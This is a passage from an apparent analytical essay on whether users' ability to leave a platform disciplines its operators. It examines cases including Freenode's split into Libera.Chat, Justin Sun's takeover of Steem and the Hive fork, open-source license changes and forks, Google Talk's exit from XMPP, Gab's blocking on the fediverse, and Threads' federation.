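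Participants listed an average of 5.3 platforms. Arrows from Facebook to Instagram or Facebook Messenger made up 15 per cent of the total. Meta owns all three services, so anyone who made these moves to escape the company did not succeed.

In about a fifth of moves, participants chose the new platform because it was popular with their friends or the public. A quarter of the moves away from Twitter were due to discomfort, and about half of those were about its change of leadership. Roughly one in eight moves away from Twitter was therefore a response to the new owner, so some people do leave because of an operator's conduct.

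Some participants moved to get away from people they knew. One did not want to share certain things with a grandmother after older relatives joined Facebook. Others used LinkedIn for work and Instagram for entertainment. These people used several accounts to keep their contacts separate, and might not want a single account that reached everyone. The models of migration, by contrast, assume that a service becomes more valuable as more contacts join.

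Solomonik and colleagues could not reliably work out why people stayed on a network, because survey participants drew arrows only for moves they had made. Participants also had to remember choices from many years ago, and could pick their reasons from a list the researchers had prepared.

### Changing servers on Mastodon

People who change Mastodon server can usually keep the same contacts, unlike people who join Mastodon from Twitter, because the two networks are not connected. Changing Mastodon server is the closest parallel in these studies to changing host on the AT Protocol. A 2023 study by Zia and colleagues found that 4 per cent of the Twitter users who had joined Mastodon had already changed server. Many left large general servers for smaller ones devoted to subjects such as history or artificial intelligence.

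Contacts seem to have influenced these choices, even though people could follow each other from any server. On average, 47 per cent of a switcher's Twitter contacts who had also joined Mastodon joined the switcher's new server at some point, and 11 per cent joined the old one. Most of those on the new server had arrived before the switcher. Friends may have recommended the server, or people may have liked its local timeline, which shows all its users' posts. But shared interests could also explain the pattern, since historians would tend to choose a history server without any prompting. Unlike Quelle and colleagues, the researchers did not match similar users.

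*Fediverse Migrations* (Zia, He and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found that few Mastodon users had ever moved their accounts. Of 516,505 people in the public directories of 6,899 servers, 8,745, or 1.7 per cent, had done so. Nearly two-thirds of the moves took place in November and December 2022, when newcomers from Twitter were still learning how Mastodon worked. The study could not include about 4,000 other servers because they were offline, so it omits anyone who left a failing server before it closed, who would have been among the most useful people to study.

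The organisation behind Mastodon lost more users than it gained in these moves. About 37 per cent of switchers (some 3,200 people) left one of its two main servers, while fewer than 600 moved to the larger of the two. The most likely explanation is that newcomers had joined the best-known server and later found one that suited them better, although the pattern resembles exit from the largest operator.

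Zia and colleagues report that the typical switcher had 1 follower before moving and 72 after, and so suggest that people switch to gain followers. This comparison is doubtful because they identified switchers by a notice on the old account that its owner had moved, so they must have looked at that account after the move. By then Mastodon would have transferred most of the followers to the new account. The single follower is probably what remained, and the typical switcher may have had many more before moving.

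The researchers considered it difficult to quantify how many people left because they disagreed with how a server was run, and did not measure it. Three of the people interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) had changed servers to find moderation closer to their values. So an administrator's conduct can drive users away, but nobody knows how often it does or whether administrators change their rules to prevent it.

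None of these studies follows people who changed host on the AT Protocol. Its public records would suit such research well, because the identity directory dates each change of host and anyone can see who follows whom. Researchers could repeat Quelle and colleagues' matched comparison using changes of host instead of new accounts. Someone who changes host can still reach everyone, so a contact's move should matter only as news or as a recommendation, and one contact's move should often be enough to prompt another. If people instead waited until many of their contacts had moved, that might mean they feared Bluesky would cut off the new host.

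## Communities that moved together on IRC and Steem

Most of the academics who joined Bluesky did so one by one and kept their X accounts. On two smaller networks, Steem in March 2020 and Freenode in May 2021, users moved in groups, following the people who had been running the network.

### Freenode's owner and its volunteers

Freenode was a network for IRC (Internet Relay Chat), an open protocol for live text conversation. Users connect with any IRC program and join channels, each devoted to a project or subject. IRC networks don't pass messages to each other, so two people can talk only if they connect to the same network. Many free-software projects answered their users' questions on Freenode. *Freenode IRC staff resign en masse after takeover by Korea’s “crown prince”* (Salter, 2021) reported that the network had roughly 75,000 to 90,000 users.

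Volunteers ran the IRC network Freenode but did not own its name. According to Libera Chat, the network they later founded, Freenode's domain name and other unspecified assets went to the entrepreneur Andrew Lee in 2017, when Freenode was joining with Private Internet Access, a VPN company. The staff received assurances that the company would have no say in operations.

In early 2021 new adverts appeared on Freenode's website without warning. The head of staff resigned, and the volunteers elected Tom Wesley to replace her. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Libera Chat*, Lee then allegedly removed a blog post explaining the change. On 11 May he appointed someone new to oversee the network's infrastructure. Lawyers told the staff they would probably lose a case over a contract the previous head had signed. On 19 May most of the staff resigned and opened a replacement, Libera.Chat.

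Lee denied their account. He said he had given Freenode millions of dollars and that its servers were rightfully his, and he accused Wesley of attempting a hostile takeover. It's FOSS's *Open Source World's Favorite IRC Network Freenode is in Turmoil* objected that much of the coverage attacked Lee personally. Users could leave without a court ruling, though a court might well have agreed with Lee about ownership.

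SourceHut (2021), a code-hosting service, moved its five channels on the first day and told its users where to connect. The University of Cologne's *Freenode staff mass resignation* (2021) reported that within 24 hours all the major groups of channels had counterparts on the new network. Some of those counterparts may have been empty, so the report is better evidence of how fast project leaders acted than of how many users followed them.

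Freenode's new management responded by taking over hundreds of channels, many of which were directing visitors to Libera.Chat. Programmer DD describes project members losing control of their channels in *Why Freenode’s Takeover Sparked a Massive IRC Exodus*. In June Freenode restarted on new software without its old name and channel registrations, so even people who had stayed had to register again. Libera.Chat was the larger network by that summer. It is hard to say how many people left Freenode altogether, because a person can stay connected to both networks and be counted on each.

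### Why Freenode's users could move within days

Users kept their existing program and typed in a new server address. They could stay connected to both networks, so people who moved early did not lose touch with those who waited.

They also didn't have to guess what everyone else would do. Biglaiser and colleagues' discouraging result about migration doesn't cover people who can agree on a day to move, and a software project's leaders can set one. If 200 people use a project's channels and its leaders announce a new address "effective today", each of the 200 knows where to find the others. Projects could publish the address on their own websites, where Lee could not remove it.

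IRC servers normally relay messages without storing them, so users had no archive of posts to export. They had to register their nicknames again, but they left much less behind than someone who changes servers on Mastodon.

The replacement also had experienced staff from the start. MakeUseOf's *Freenode Developers Resign From Project Following Hostile Takeover by Korean Crown Prince* reported that 20 or 30 volunteers quit. These volunteers, not Lee, had dealt with the organisations that lent Freenode its servers, so they could hope to keep the same sponsors. A group of users without such staff would have had to find administrators and servers before anyone could move.

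Even in these favourable conditions, the possibility that users would leave did not make Lee back down. Users told him in Freenode's own channel and in letters that they opposed his taking control, but he pressed his claim anyway. After they left, his management treated the remaining projects worse than before. He may have cared more about control than about keeping users, or he may have thought that few would leave. Libera.Chat gave people somewhere to go after the threat of leaving had failed.

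The years from 2017 to 2021 are harder to judge. Lee owned the name throughout and apparently left the volunteers alone. This could be because he feared a walkout, or because he wasn't interested in running a chat network.

### How Justin Sun took control of Steem

Steem is a blockchain whose ledger records posts, votes and payments. Its best-known app, Steemit, resembles Reddit and pays people in Steem's own coins for writing popular posts. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs five years of the elections that decide who runs the blockchain.

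1. A user locks up coins and receives voting power in proportion. Unlocking them takes 13 weeks.
2. The user can support up to 30 candidates, giving each of them the full weight of those coins, or can let someone else vote on their behalf.
3. The 20 candidates with the most support become block producers, who take turns adding to the ledger.
4. Any change to the rules needs the agreement of 17 of the 20. The producers can also block accounts.

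Under these rules, someone with 51 of every 100 votes can fill all 20 seats, because the same 51 votes count in full for each candidate. If each vote could go to only one candidate, the holders of the other 49 could win ten seats if they coordinated well. A single bloc would then need about 81 per cent of the votes to be sure of 17 seats. Li and colleagues suggest a limit of this kind, along with a delay before new votes take effect. Turnout was also low. Steem had more than a million users, but Li and colleagues found only 73,430 accounts that had ever taken part in the elections.

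In early 2020 Justin Sun, who founded the blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc., the company behind the Steemit app. The purchase included about 20 per cent of all Steem coins, which the company had created for itself at the start and had promised not to vote with. Nobody had settled whether the promise bound Sun. On 24 February the block producers adopted new software that stopped five accounts, including the company's main one, from voting or transferring coins. The producers had reason to fear those accounts' votes, but from Sun's perspective they had frozen property he had just bought.

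On 2 March newcomers replaced all 20 producers within an hour and lifted the freeze. Sun's frozen coins did not carry enough votes to do this alone, and much of the voting power came from exchanges, which hold coins for people who trade them. Binance, Huobi and Poloniex together committed more than 42 million units, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Li and colleagues identified eight accounts that chose exactly the same candidates that day through the same representative. Three belonged to exchanges, and the producers had frozen three others. Customers who had bought coins only to trade them may have helped Sun without knowing it.

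To measure the change, Li and colleagues credited each block to the voters who had elected its producer, in proportion to their coins. They then found the smallest number of voters who together accounted for more than half the blocks.

| Time | Steem | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 49 | – |
| Around 2 March 2020 | 2 | – |
| Just before Hive's launch | 14 | – |
| Hive's launch, 20 March | 5 | 29 |

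Steem had never been very democratic, since even 49 voters are very few for a network of that size. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) had already found that a few large holders were behind most of the blocks produced over about a month.

The exchanges came closer than Sun to changing course under pressure. By 3 March Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes and denied taking bribes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Customers could have moved their coins elsewhere, and that threat may have constrained the two exchanges. But they may only have been embarrassed, and Sun's candidates had already won. Poloniex kept voting for another two and a half months.

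### Hive's copied accounts and uncopied readers

The displaced producers gave up on Steem and launched a network fork called Hive on 20 March. It began with a copy of Steem's first 41,818,752 blocks, which held everyone's accounts, posts, follows and balances. Hive left out about 83.2 million coins belonging to Sun and some of the producers then in office, according to CoinDesk (2020). Its founders had objected to one group controlling the ledger, but they too decided whose coins would count. They also delayed the effect of new votes so that nobody could repeat the takeover in an hour.

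Of the 27 leading producers before the takeover, 25 continued on Hive, and all 27 stopped producing blocks on Steem within two months. Ordinary users were less united. In *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks*, Ba, Dileo and colleagues (2025) followed existing accounts from the split until January 2021. They didn't have to match names across the two networks, because each user had the same account on both.

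| After the split | Social activity | Financial activity |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Steem only | 43,339 (67%) | 12,757 (44%) |
| Did something on Hive | 21,454 (33%) | 16,295 (56%) |
| Inactive on both | 1,287,321 | 1,218,535 |

The percentages are shares of active users. Anyone who took a single action on Hive is counted in the second row, even if they kept using Steem, so at most a third of those who still posted, voted or followed people had moved. The financial figure may exaggerate the move even more, because Hive gave most holders of Steem coins an equal number of its own coins, and someone who logged in once just to sell them would count as having moved.

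Ba and colleagues also divided users into groups according to who dealt with whom. Groups at the edge of the network were more likely to move. Among people who paid each other, groups with denser connections had more members who stayed (a correlation of 0.58). Ba and colleagues suggest that people influence each other more strongly through money than through posts. But people who earned well on Steem had the most to lose by leaving, and they may also have had the most dealings with each other.

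A copied balance is usable at once because owning a coin consists of an entry in the ledger, though the coin's price depends on finding buyers. A copied follower doesn't help a writer until that person opens the new app. A writer with 300 active followers on Steem would have had the complete list on Hive on its first day, but if her followers behaved like the average active user, only about 100 of them did anything social there. Copying the accounts saved people from opening a second one and finding their contacts again, but it could not make them read on Hive what they could still read on Steem.

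Apps could bring their users along, much as software projects did on IRC. Steem's most popular app, the card game Splinterlands, announced that it was moving to Hive (BlockchainGamer.biz, *Top blockchain game Splinterlands is moving from Steem to Hive*), and its players did not each have to choose a ledger.

Hive was no better than Libera.Chat at restraining the operator. The plan for Hive became public in mid-March, two weeks after the takeover. Anyone buying into a blockchain knows that others can copy it, but this had not deterred Sun. He publicly stood by what he had done even as some of Steemit's employees resigned. In May, a further change to Steem's software confiscated coins from some community members. One of them told CoinDesk he was losing coins worth about $1 million.

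The departure may have made that easier. In the days before Hive's launch, it took 14 voters to account for half of Steem's blocks, but on launch day it took only 5. Hirschman had worried that people who leave take their influence with them. Steem's critics still owned coins there, but most of the candidates they would have voted for were now running Hive.

### When companies close their code

Open-source software provides more cases to compare, because several companies have recently withdrawn the open licences of programs they own, usually to stop cloud companies such as Amazon from selling them as a service without paying. The old licence still covers earlier versions, so anyone can make a software fork from the last open one.

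Foster and Germonprez's *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026) uses netnography, the study of communities through their online activity and discussions, to examine three projects whose owners changed the licence without the other contributors' consent. In all three, the owner justified the change with accusations of freeriding. Some of those affected then rebelled by starting a fork.

Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, had already counted who wrote the code before and after each split. She collected the changes from GitHub and traced contributors' employers through their profiles, email addresses and, for the more active ones, searches by hand. Slides from the conference FOSDEM give some of the results:

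| Project and date of new licence | Who wrote it before | Fork | Who wrote the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, February 2021 | Almost entirely employees | OpenSearch | Amazon and other newcomers |
| Terraform, August 2023 | 21 employees wrote over 93% | OpenTofu | 31 people at 11 companies, none from Terraform |
| Redis, March 2024 | 12 outsiders made 54% of changes | Valkey | 29 people at 10 companies, 18 from Redis |

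The Valkey figures cover its first six months, and the OpenTofu figures cover its first year. Both leave out people who made fewer than five changes.

Fogel argued that project leaders compromise because contributors can leave with the code. By that reasoning, Redis was most at risk, because outsiders made more than half the changes to its code, although most of these were small. Redis changed the licence anyway, and six months later no outsider was making five or more changes. HashiCorp, which owned Terraform, risked losing customers but hardly any programmers. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking it to reconsider, and it refused.

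Elastic, the owner of Elasticsearch, did make the program open source again in August 2024 by adding an open licence, as *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes. Redis did the same in May 2025. Elastic's reversal provides answers to the first three questions of the test for discipline, since the company had taken a specific step in 2021, a well-funded fork had competed with it since then, and its conduct changed.

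Elastic may have had other reasons for the change. Foster cites an analyst, Stephens, who found no evidence that closing the code had improved such companies' finances. Elastic may have reversed a policy that wasn't helping its finances, though competition from the fork could be one reason it didn't help. Amazon had also spent three years building its own version by then, so Elastic may have had less to lose by letting others sell the program. Elastic is still a better candidate than Freenode or Steem for an operator that was disciplined, but its users waited three and a half years for the reversal.

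Other owners met less resistance. MongoDB dropped its database's open-source licence in 2018 without provoking a fork, and Amazon sold a service compatible with software written for MongoDB. In February 2024, Buoyant, which employs all the maintainers of the networking program Linkerd, limited ready-made stable versions to its customers. Eight months later it said that the change had doubled its recurring revenue and made it profitable. Buoyant spent some of the money on more staff for the open project, so the project's users may also have benefited.

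### Forks that failed and plans that companies dropped

Foster counted about 18 projects whose owners had abandoned open licences since 2018, but found only five lasting forks. All five resulted from decisions by three companies, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Someone who knew only the famous forks would overestimate how often users respond to a closed licence by starting one.

The five don't include forks that soon died, and attempts that never attracted a second developer are even harder to find. *Freedom and Forking in Open Source Software* describes strong social pressure against forking, because it causes conflict and duplicates work. Some people who wanted to fork a project presumably never said so in public.

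The list of 18 also omits companies that considered closing their code and decided against it, and this gap matters more for judging how well the threat of a fork disciplines companies. The public record would show 18 closures if 40 companies had considered the step and 22 had dropped it for fear of a fork, or if 20 had considered it and 2 had dropped it for the same reason. The threat would have stopped 55 per cent of the plans in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

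Freenode and Steem are well known because their users left, so they can't show how often operators give way. If Lee had reinstated the blog post and left Wesley in charge, there would have been no Libera.Chat and probably no news reports. Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting from disputed announcements, such as a new licence, fee or moderation rule, and following each one whether or not anybody left. They could then compare how often operators withdrew their plans where users could easily leave and where they couldn't. They would still miss plans that operators dropped in private, unless former staff or internal documents revealed them.

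## Servers facing a larger operator on XMPP and the fediverse

Freenode's volunteers and Steem's block producers had to leave their networks to get away from the operator. On a network of connected servers, an independent administrator can stay on the network and cut off the operator, and the operator can also cut her off. Google Talk, Gab and Threads were all larger than most of the servers around them, and in each case at least one side cut off the other.

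### How Google joined an open network and left it

XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, is an open protocol for instant messaging. As with email, a user with an account on one server can chat with people on any other. According to Ars Technica's *A decade and half of instability* (2021), Google launched an XMPP chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 and promised to connect it with any other service that supported the protocol. On 17 January 2006, Teitelbaum's *Google Talk XMPP Federation Goes Live* (2006) relayed the news that Google had opened the connection.

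Google was then new to messaging. Tech Monitor pointed out that AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft ran the three biggest networks and that none of them was among Google's partners, which were smaller companies such as Earthlink and Tiscali. Google's users needed people to talk to, and the open network had some. In its announcement, quoted in Search Engine Watch's *Open Federation Comes to Google Talk*, Google promised contact with "millions of users". On its developer page, it argued that nobody should need an account on every service to reach their friends. According to Himinkool's *Chatting with Lotus Sametime* (2006), hundreds of services were connecting by December 2006, and IBM had added XMPP to its workplace chat program.

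Seven years later Google no longer needed the other servers. Ploum (2023) recalls in *How to Kill a Decentralised Network (such as the Fediverse)* that an XMPP user's contact list typically consisted of Google users and "a few geeks". Nobody seems to have published a count, but in 2014 a reader of the Linux news site LWN guessed that Google had more users than all the other connected XMPP servers combined.

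In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Talk that could not exchange messages with other companies' servers. Google's Nikhyl Singhal called this a difficult decision and said Talk had been designed for businesses, whereas Hangouts was meant to be social and always available, according to Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?*. Google also blamed XMPP's weak support and limited capabilities, PCWorld (2013) reported. The digital rights group EFF complained that Google did not warn its users, whose friends on other servers stopped appearing as available. Ploum had to open a Google account to keep in touch with his friends.

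Google's old Talk servers were still exchanging messages with some outside servers in March 2015, according to *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (fippo, 2015), a post for the foundation that maintains the protocol. Accounts of this episode often say that Google cut the connection in 2013. The remaining connection mattered little because Google had moved its users to Hangouts, which lacked it. Confusingly, a Hangouts user could still look available to a friend on another server, but the friend's messages never arrived.

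The outside servers cut the connection more abruptly. In May 2014 jabber.org and a number of other servers began to refuse unencrypted connections between servers. XMPP's specification had required support for encrypting these connections since 2004, but Google had never added it. The servers therefore cut themselves off from the largest operator on their network. Their demand was clear and Google could easily have met it. The LWN reader wrote that many of Google's business customers relied on the connection, so some of its own users stood to benefit too. Ten months later Google still had not added the encryption.

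Being large did not help outside companies much either. Microsoft connected its Outlook.com mail service to Google's chat in May 2013, the same month Google announced Hangouts. By early 2015 Microsoft was removing the link and, according to Disruptive Telephony, had no real choice. Google closed the old Talk service in 2017, which ended the remaining connections.

### Did Google kill XMPP?

Ploum, who once volunteered to debug Google's connection to other XMPP servers, thinks the damage to XMPP began long before Hangouts. Google's implementation was closed and left out parts of the protocol, and the connection sometimes failed for hours or days. Other developers held back features that would not work with Google Talk, and avatars took "an awful long time" to arrive. When Google left, users on other servers lost most of their contacts at once, and he believes XMPP never recovered.

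Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, rejected the comparison two weeks after Ploum made it. In *What to know about Threads*, Rochko (2023) wrote that XMPP "did not exist on its own outside of nerd circles". On this view, Google brought most of the users and later took them away, leaving XMPP roughly as it had been before.

XMPP also had problems that Google's departure did not cause. In a chat log from March 2014, a member of the XMPP Standards Foundation (2014) said his biggest wishes for the protocol were file transfers that worked and a good app on every kind of phone, with group chat and without draining the battery. Closed messaging apps already offered these features. Even if developers had spent years adapting to Google instead of building these features, as Ploum might reply, the independent servers had been free to improve without Google in the year since Hangouts.

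Ploum and Rochko may agree about the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 million people used independent servers in 2005, 3 million in 2012 and 2 million in 2015. Ploum would say that the network lost a third of its users when Google left, while Rochko would say that it only went back to its 2005 size. To show that Google killed XMPP, Ploum would have to show that XMPP would have grown larger without Google. He is convinced that it would have, but he admits that nobody can know.

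PCWorld reported that Peter Saint-Andre, who then ran the XMPP foundation, said Google could stop supporting the protocol but couldn't kill it. He was right, since people still use XMPP, but its survival did not help users like Ploum, whose friends were on Google's service.

An operator can do this sort of harm without intending it. The Nexus of Privacy's *Embrace, Extend, and Exploit* argues that Google did not set out to destroy XMPP, and draws a parallel with Mastodon's past. Mastodon first used an older protocol, OStatus, and became the largest project on it. It extended the protocol to suit its needs, then adopted ActivityPub and dropped OStatus, which ended most use of OStatus elsewhere. Smaller projects had to follow or lose contact with Mastodon's users.

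Whether the other servers ever changed what Google did matters more to the question of discipline than whether Google killed XMPP. They probably attracted Google to federation in 2006, when it was small and wanted their users. After that, neither complaints nor the 2014 cut-off brought it back.

### Gab's year on the fediverse

The far-right social network Gab moved to a modified copy of Mastodon's software on 4 July 2019 so that people could use Gab through Mastodon's apps. Google had banned Gab's own app from its store for hate speech, but a typical Mastodon app can connect to any server the user specifies. According to the Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*, Gab had hinted at the plan in May, when it tweeted that forking Mastodon could have "instantly got Gab into both App Stores".

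Mastodon's code is open, so its makers could not stop Gab from using it. In a statement, Mastodon (2019) called Gab's views the opposite of its own, blocked Gab on the servers it ran and left other administrators to decide for themselves. By mid-July every administrator Rochko knew had blocked Gab. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) quotes him as saying, "Essentially, they're isolated." According to The Verge's *Mastodon was built to be a kinder, more decentralized version of Twitter* (2019), administrators acted quickly in part because many large servers already had rules against racism.

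Several app makers also blocked Gab, either by refusing logins to its server or by hiding everything that came from it. These blocks threatened Gab more directly, because it had adopted Mastodon's software to get onto phones. The app makers may have acted to protect their own apps as well as on principle. In a post that Tsai (2019) quotes, Gab said that Google had started banning fediverse apps and had given Gab's own app seven days to comply with its demands. Gab protested that the app contained no posts and only connected to whatever server the user chose. Other developers whose apps worked the same way had reason to fear that Google would remove those apps from its store.

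Gab claimed about a million registered accounts, enough to make it one of the largest servers on the fediverse, if not the largest. Registered accounts are a poor measure of how many people used it. If 85 per cent of them had been dormant, as on the AT Protocol, about 150,000 people would have been active over three months. Gab's users had followed each other before the move, so like the choir that moves together, they had few existing contacts to lose if other servers cut them off.

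In 2020 Gab switched off its connection to other servers but kept using Mastodon's code. Donald Trump's network, Truth Social, also runs on that code without connecting to the fediverse. Sacra's *Mastodon Forks Become Closed Platforms* argues that both gave up a source of growth, because people on other servers could not discover their users. Gab was getting little growth that way by then. The blocks probably made the connection less worth maintaining, but Gab had been a closed service until 2019 and could easily become one again.

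The blocks therefore limited how far Gab's posts travelled and may have shortened its stay, but there is no sign that they changed how it moderated. This was hardly a failure for the administrators, because the blocks kept Gab's users away from their own users whether or not Gab changed. Mastodon's statement describes a user base with many people from marginalised groups, whom companies like Twitter had often failed to protect.

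### Threads connects in stages

Gab was unwelcome but fairly small. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023 to compete with Twitter, was soon many times larger than the fediverse Meta planned to connect it to. Willison (2024) reports that by March 2024 Threads had more than 130 million monthly users, while Mastodon had about a million active ones.

Meta opened the connection slowly.

1. In December 2023 it began a test, Fortune (2023) reported.
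2. In March 2024 adults with public profiles in a few countries could choose to share their posts. People on other servers could then follow them, like their posts and reply, as Meta's *Threads has entered the fediverse* (2024) explains. But Threads users could not follow anyone in return or see those replies in the app, and Social Media Today noted that Threads did not share posts with polls or restricted replies.
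3. By the summer of 2024 Meta had opened sharing to more than 100 countries, according to MediaPost's *Threads Expands Fediverse Posting To 100 Countries*. Peters, in *Meta is connecting Threads more deeply with the fediverse*, reported that people on Threads could now see and like replies from other servers.
4. In December 2024 they could follow people on Mastodon.
5. In June 2025 they got a separate feed for posts from those people, with the newest first, as MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Threads' 'Fediverse' Functionality* describes.

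A Mastodon user who follows someone on Threads sees that person's posts among everyone else's, but a Threads user still has to turn on sharing and then open the separate feed to see posts from Mastodon. In early 2025, Threads users could not answer a reply from Mastodon, so a conversation between the two ended after one exchange. Threads also did not let Mastodon users see who followed whom at the time.

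Few Threads accounts were visible from Mastodon. *FediverseSharing* (Jeong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server, had a record of 25,873 of them in January 2025. That is about one in 5,000 of the accounts Threads had the previous March, and a smaller share if Threads had grown since. More people must have turned on fediverse sharing, because a server records a Threads account only when one of the server's users looks it up or interacts with it.

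Jeong and colleagues also found that Mastodon users replied to and liked Threads users' posts far more often than the reverse. Threads users could not respond for part of that time, so a lack of interest doesn't fully explain the gap. The Mastodon users in the study, all of whom had replied to someone on Threads, posted about 31 per cent more often after the March 2024 launch. The study had no comparison group and left out people who avoided Threads, but it suggests that some Mastodon users valued the connection.

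### The pledge to block Meta

Many administrators had decided to block Threads before it could connect to the fediverse. In June 2023, when Threads was still a rumour code-named Project92, some of them started the FediPact, whose signatories promised to "block any instances owned by meta should they pop up on the fediverse" (an instance is a server). The forum post *Anti Meta Fedi Pact* reproduces the pledge, which calls the project a serious threat to the fediverse's health. Ploum published his history of XMPP that same month as a warning about Meta.

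Hundreds of servers signed the pledge to block Threads, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Should the Fediverse welcome its new surveillance-capitalism overlords?*. An earlier study by Colglazier and colleagues had found 11,025 servers on the fediverse, so even 900 signatures would be only about 8 per cent of them. But signatures are a poor measure of blocking, because some administrators blocked Threads without signing and others may have signed without blocking it. Meta said in June 2025 that Threads had interacted with over three-quarters of the fediverse's servers, according to Sacra's *Bluesky Challenges ActivityPub Fragmentation*. A single follow would presumably count as an interaction, even if the server blocked Threads the next day.

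The servers that blocked Threads probably account for a smaller share of users than of servers, because mastodon.social, the largest server, stayed connected. About 63 per cent of the Mastodon users whom Jeong and colleagues found replying to people on Threads were on that server. While it remained connected, Threads users could still reach an audience on the fediverse.

Rochko wanted Mastodon and Threads to connect. He thought a connection to Mastodon would let people leave exploitative platforms without losing their contacts, which would put "pressure on such platforms" to improve. He discusses helping Threads connect in Platformer's *How Mastodon made friends with Meta*. Kissane, in *Untangling Threads*, sees some of the same benefits, since people on Threads could find friends who had left commercial networks and could move more easily themselves. She weighs these against risks including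 Meta's access to data about people who never joined Threads and its record on moderation.

Rochko's argument depends on how many people on Threads turn sharing on. If a writer with 1,000 Threads followers moves to Mastodon, only those who have turned sharing on can follow her from Threads. Even if one in 500 has done so, ten times the rate visible from mastodon.social, she can expect to reach only two of them. The connection has therefore made leaving Threads only slightly easier for most people, and it puts little pressure on Meta.

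### Did the servers change any decision at Meta?

The best candidate for a concession by Meta to other servers is its choice to make sharing from Threads optional. This meets one objection from the fediverse, that Threads would flood other servers, because posts go out only if users opt in. But Meta had its own reasons to make sharing optional. It can't guarantee that thousands of independent servers will all delete a post once they have received it, and sending out 130 million people's posts without asking would have been reckless. Engineering could explain the slow rollout just as easily, since Meta built Threads in a few months and then had to connect it to a protocol the app wasn't designed for.

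Meta showed some interest in what administrators thought. According to Ploum, it invited the administrator of the server Fosstodon to an off-the-record meeting in 2023, but he declined and published the invitation. The invitation and Rochko's cooperation suggest that Meta wanted the connection to work smoothly and preferred not to have the fediverse against it. Neither episode shows that Meta dropped a plan.

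In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech, even though administrators had been threatening to block Threads for a year and a half and many had already done so. Mark Igra's server for social scientists, sciences.social, had decided a year earlier to wait and see (Igra 2024, *Threads*), but it blocked Threads after the announcement. Its users no longer had to see posts that the new rules allowed, but there is no sign that blocks like this one made Meta reconsider.

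Meta has recently focused on communities, which are spaces for particular interests inside Threads. Its *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, which reports that the app reached that figure in June 2026, features them prominently. They were still the main push on 1 December, when *Meta's Threads app is going all-in on communities* (Bell, 2026) reported that anyone could now nominate a new one. Some early enthusiasts have lost hope that Threads will connect fully to the fediverse. The writer Jon Henshaw, whom Tsai quotes, recalls believing that Meta's plans were "going to be for real". Meta may simply have lost interest in the connection, which few people use.

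| | Google Talk | Gab | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | By 2014, probably more users than all other connected XMPP servers together | By its own count, about a million accounts, among the most of any server | In March 2024, about 130 monthly users for every active Mastodon user |
| Who valued the connection more | Google at first, the other servers by 2013 | Gab, mainly for the apps | Probably the Mastodon users who chose to connect |
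| Who could cut it | Both sides | Other servers, app makers and Gab | Both sides |
| What happened | Google moved its users to Hangouts; outside servers then refused its unencrypted connections | Most large servers blocked Gab, and it later disconnected | Hundreds of servers pledged to block; Meta extended the connection slowly |
| What the case supports | A large operator can ignore a clear and reasonable demand | Blocks can limit a server's reach without changing its rules | Blocks protect those who want them, but no change at Meta clearly followed |

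### Why a block protects more easily than it persuades

An administrator can block Gab's posts from reaching her users in a minute, without Gab's consent, but she can get Gab to change its rules only if its managers care about losing her users. Mastodon's million active users made up less than 1 per cent of the combined users of Mastodon and Threads in March 2024, so by the cut-off calculation Threads users would have lost almost nothing even if every Mastodon server had blocked them. Most Threads users had never turned sharing on and would have lost nothing.

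A small server loses less from a block than that calculation implies. If only about 26,000 Threads accounts are visible from Mastodon, a Mastodon user who loses them can still reach about 97 per cent of the active accounts they could reach before. Administrators can therefore easily protect their users, but neither side has much to bargain with.

Servers that threaten to block an operator also have to tell it how to avoid the block. The FediPact's signatories promised to block Meta however it behaved, so Meta could gain nothing from them by moderating better. This made sense for people who wanted no contact with Meta on any terms. The XMPP servers, by contrast, would have reconnected to Google as soon as it added encryption. An offer to reconnect is a weaker incentive on Mastodon, because lifting a block doesn't restore the follows that the block deleted. A firm that changed its rules to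 end a block would have to win back those followers one by one.

Blocks have a better chance of changing a server that depends on the others. In the study by Colglazier and colleagues, a typical user of a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, while similar users unaffected by a block were at 22.8. An administrator with 200 active users might well notice such a drop and consider how to respond. Yet the blocked servers' users did not become less toxic, as measured by a program that rates how rude a post is. They may not have known that anyone wanted them to, because the software does not notify them of the block or the reason for it.

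That study could easily have missed blocks that won a concession. To measure lasting blocks, the researchers left out 1,347 that had disappeared from the public lists within 92 days. If an administrator removed a harasser and the other server lifted its block a week later, they would have left out that case. Many of the 1,347 must have disappeared for other reasons, such as a mistake or a change in how a server published its list. Someone would have to ask the administrators to find out how many were lifted after a concession.

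Administrators can add to the pressure by acting together. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) describes public lists of servers to block, some of them adopted by many Mastodon communities. A small server on a popular list can lose many of its connections at once, so its administrator has good reason to avoid being listed. However, a block covers only the address it names. Threads moved its website from threads.net to threads.com, and in 2026 a forum user, Zedstrian, noticed that several servers had blocked only the old address. If Threads began sending posts from the new one, they would reach those servers until the administrators updated their lists.

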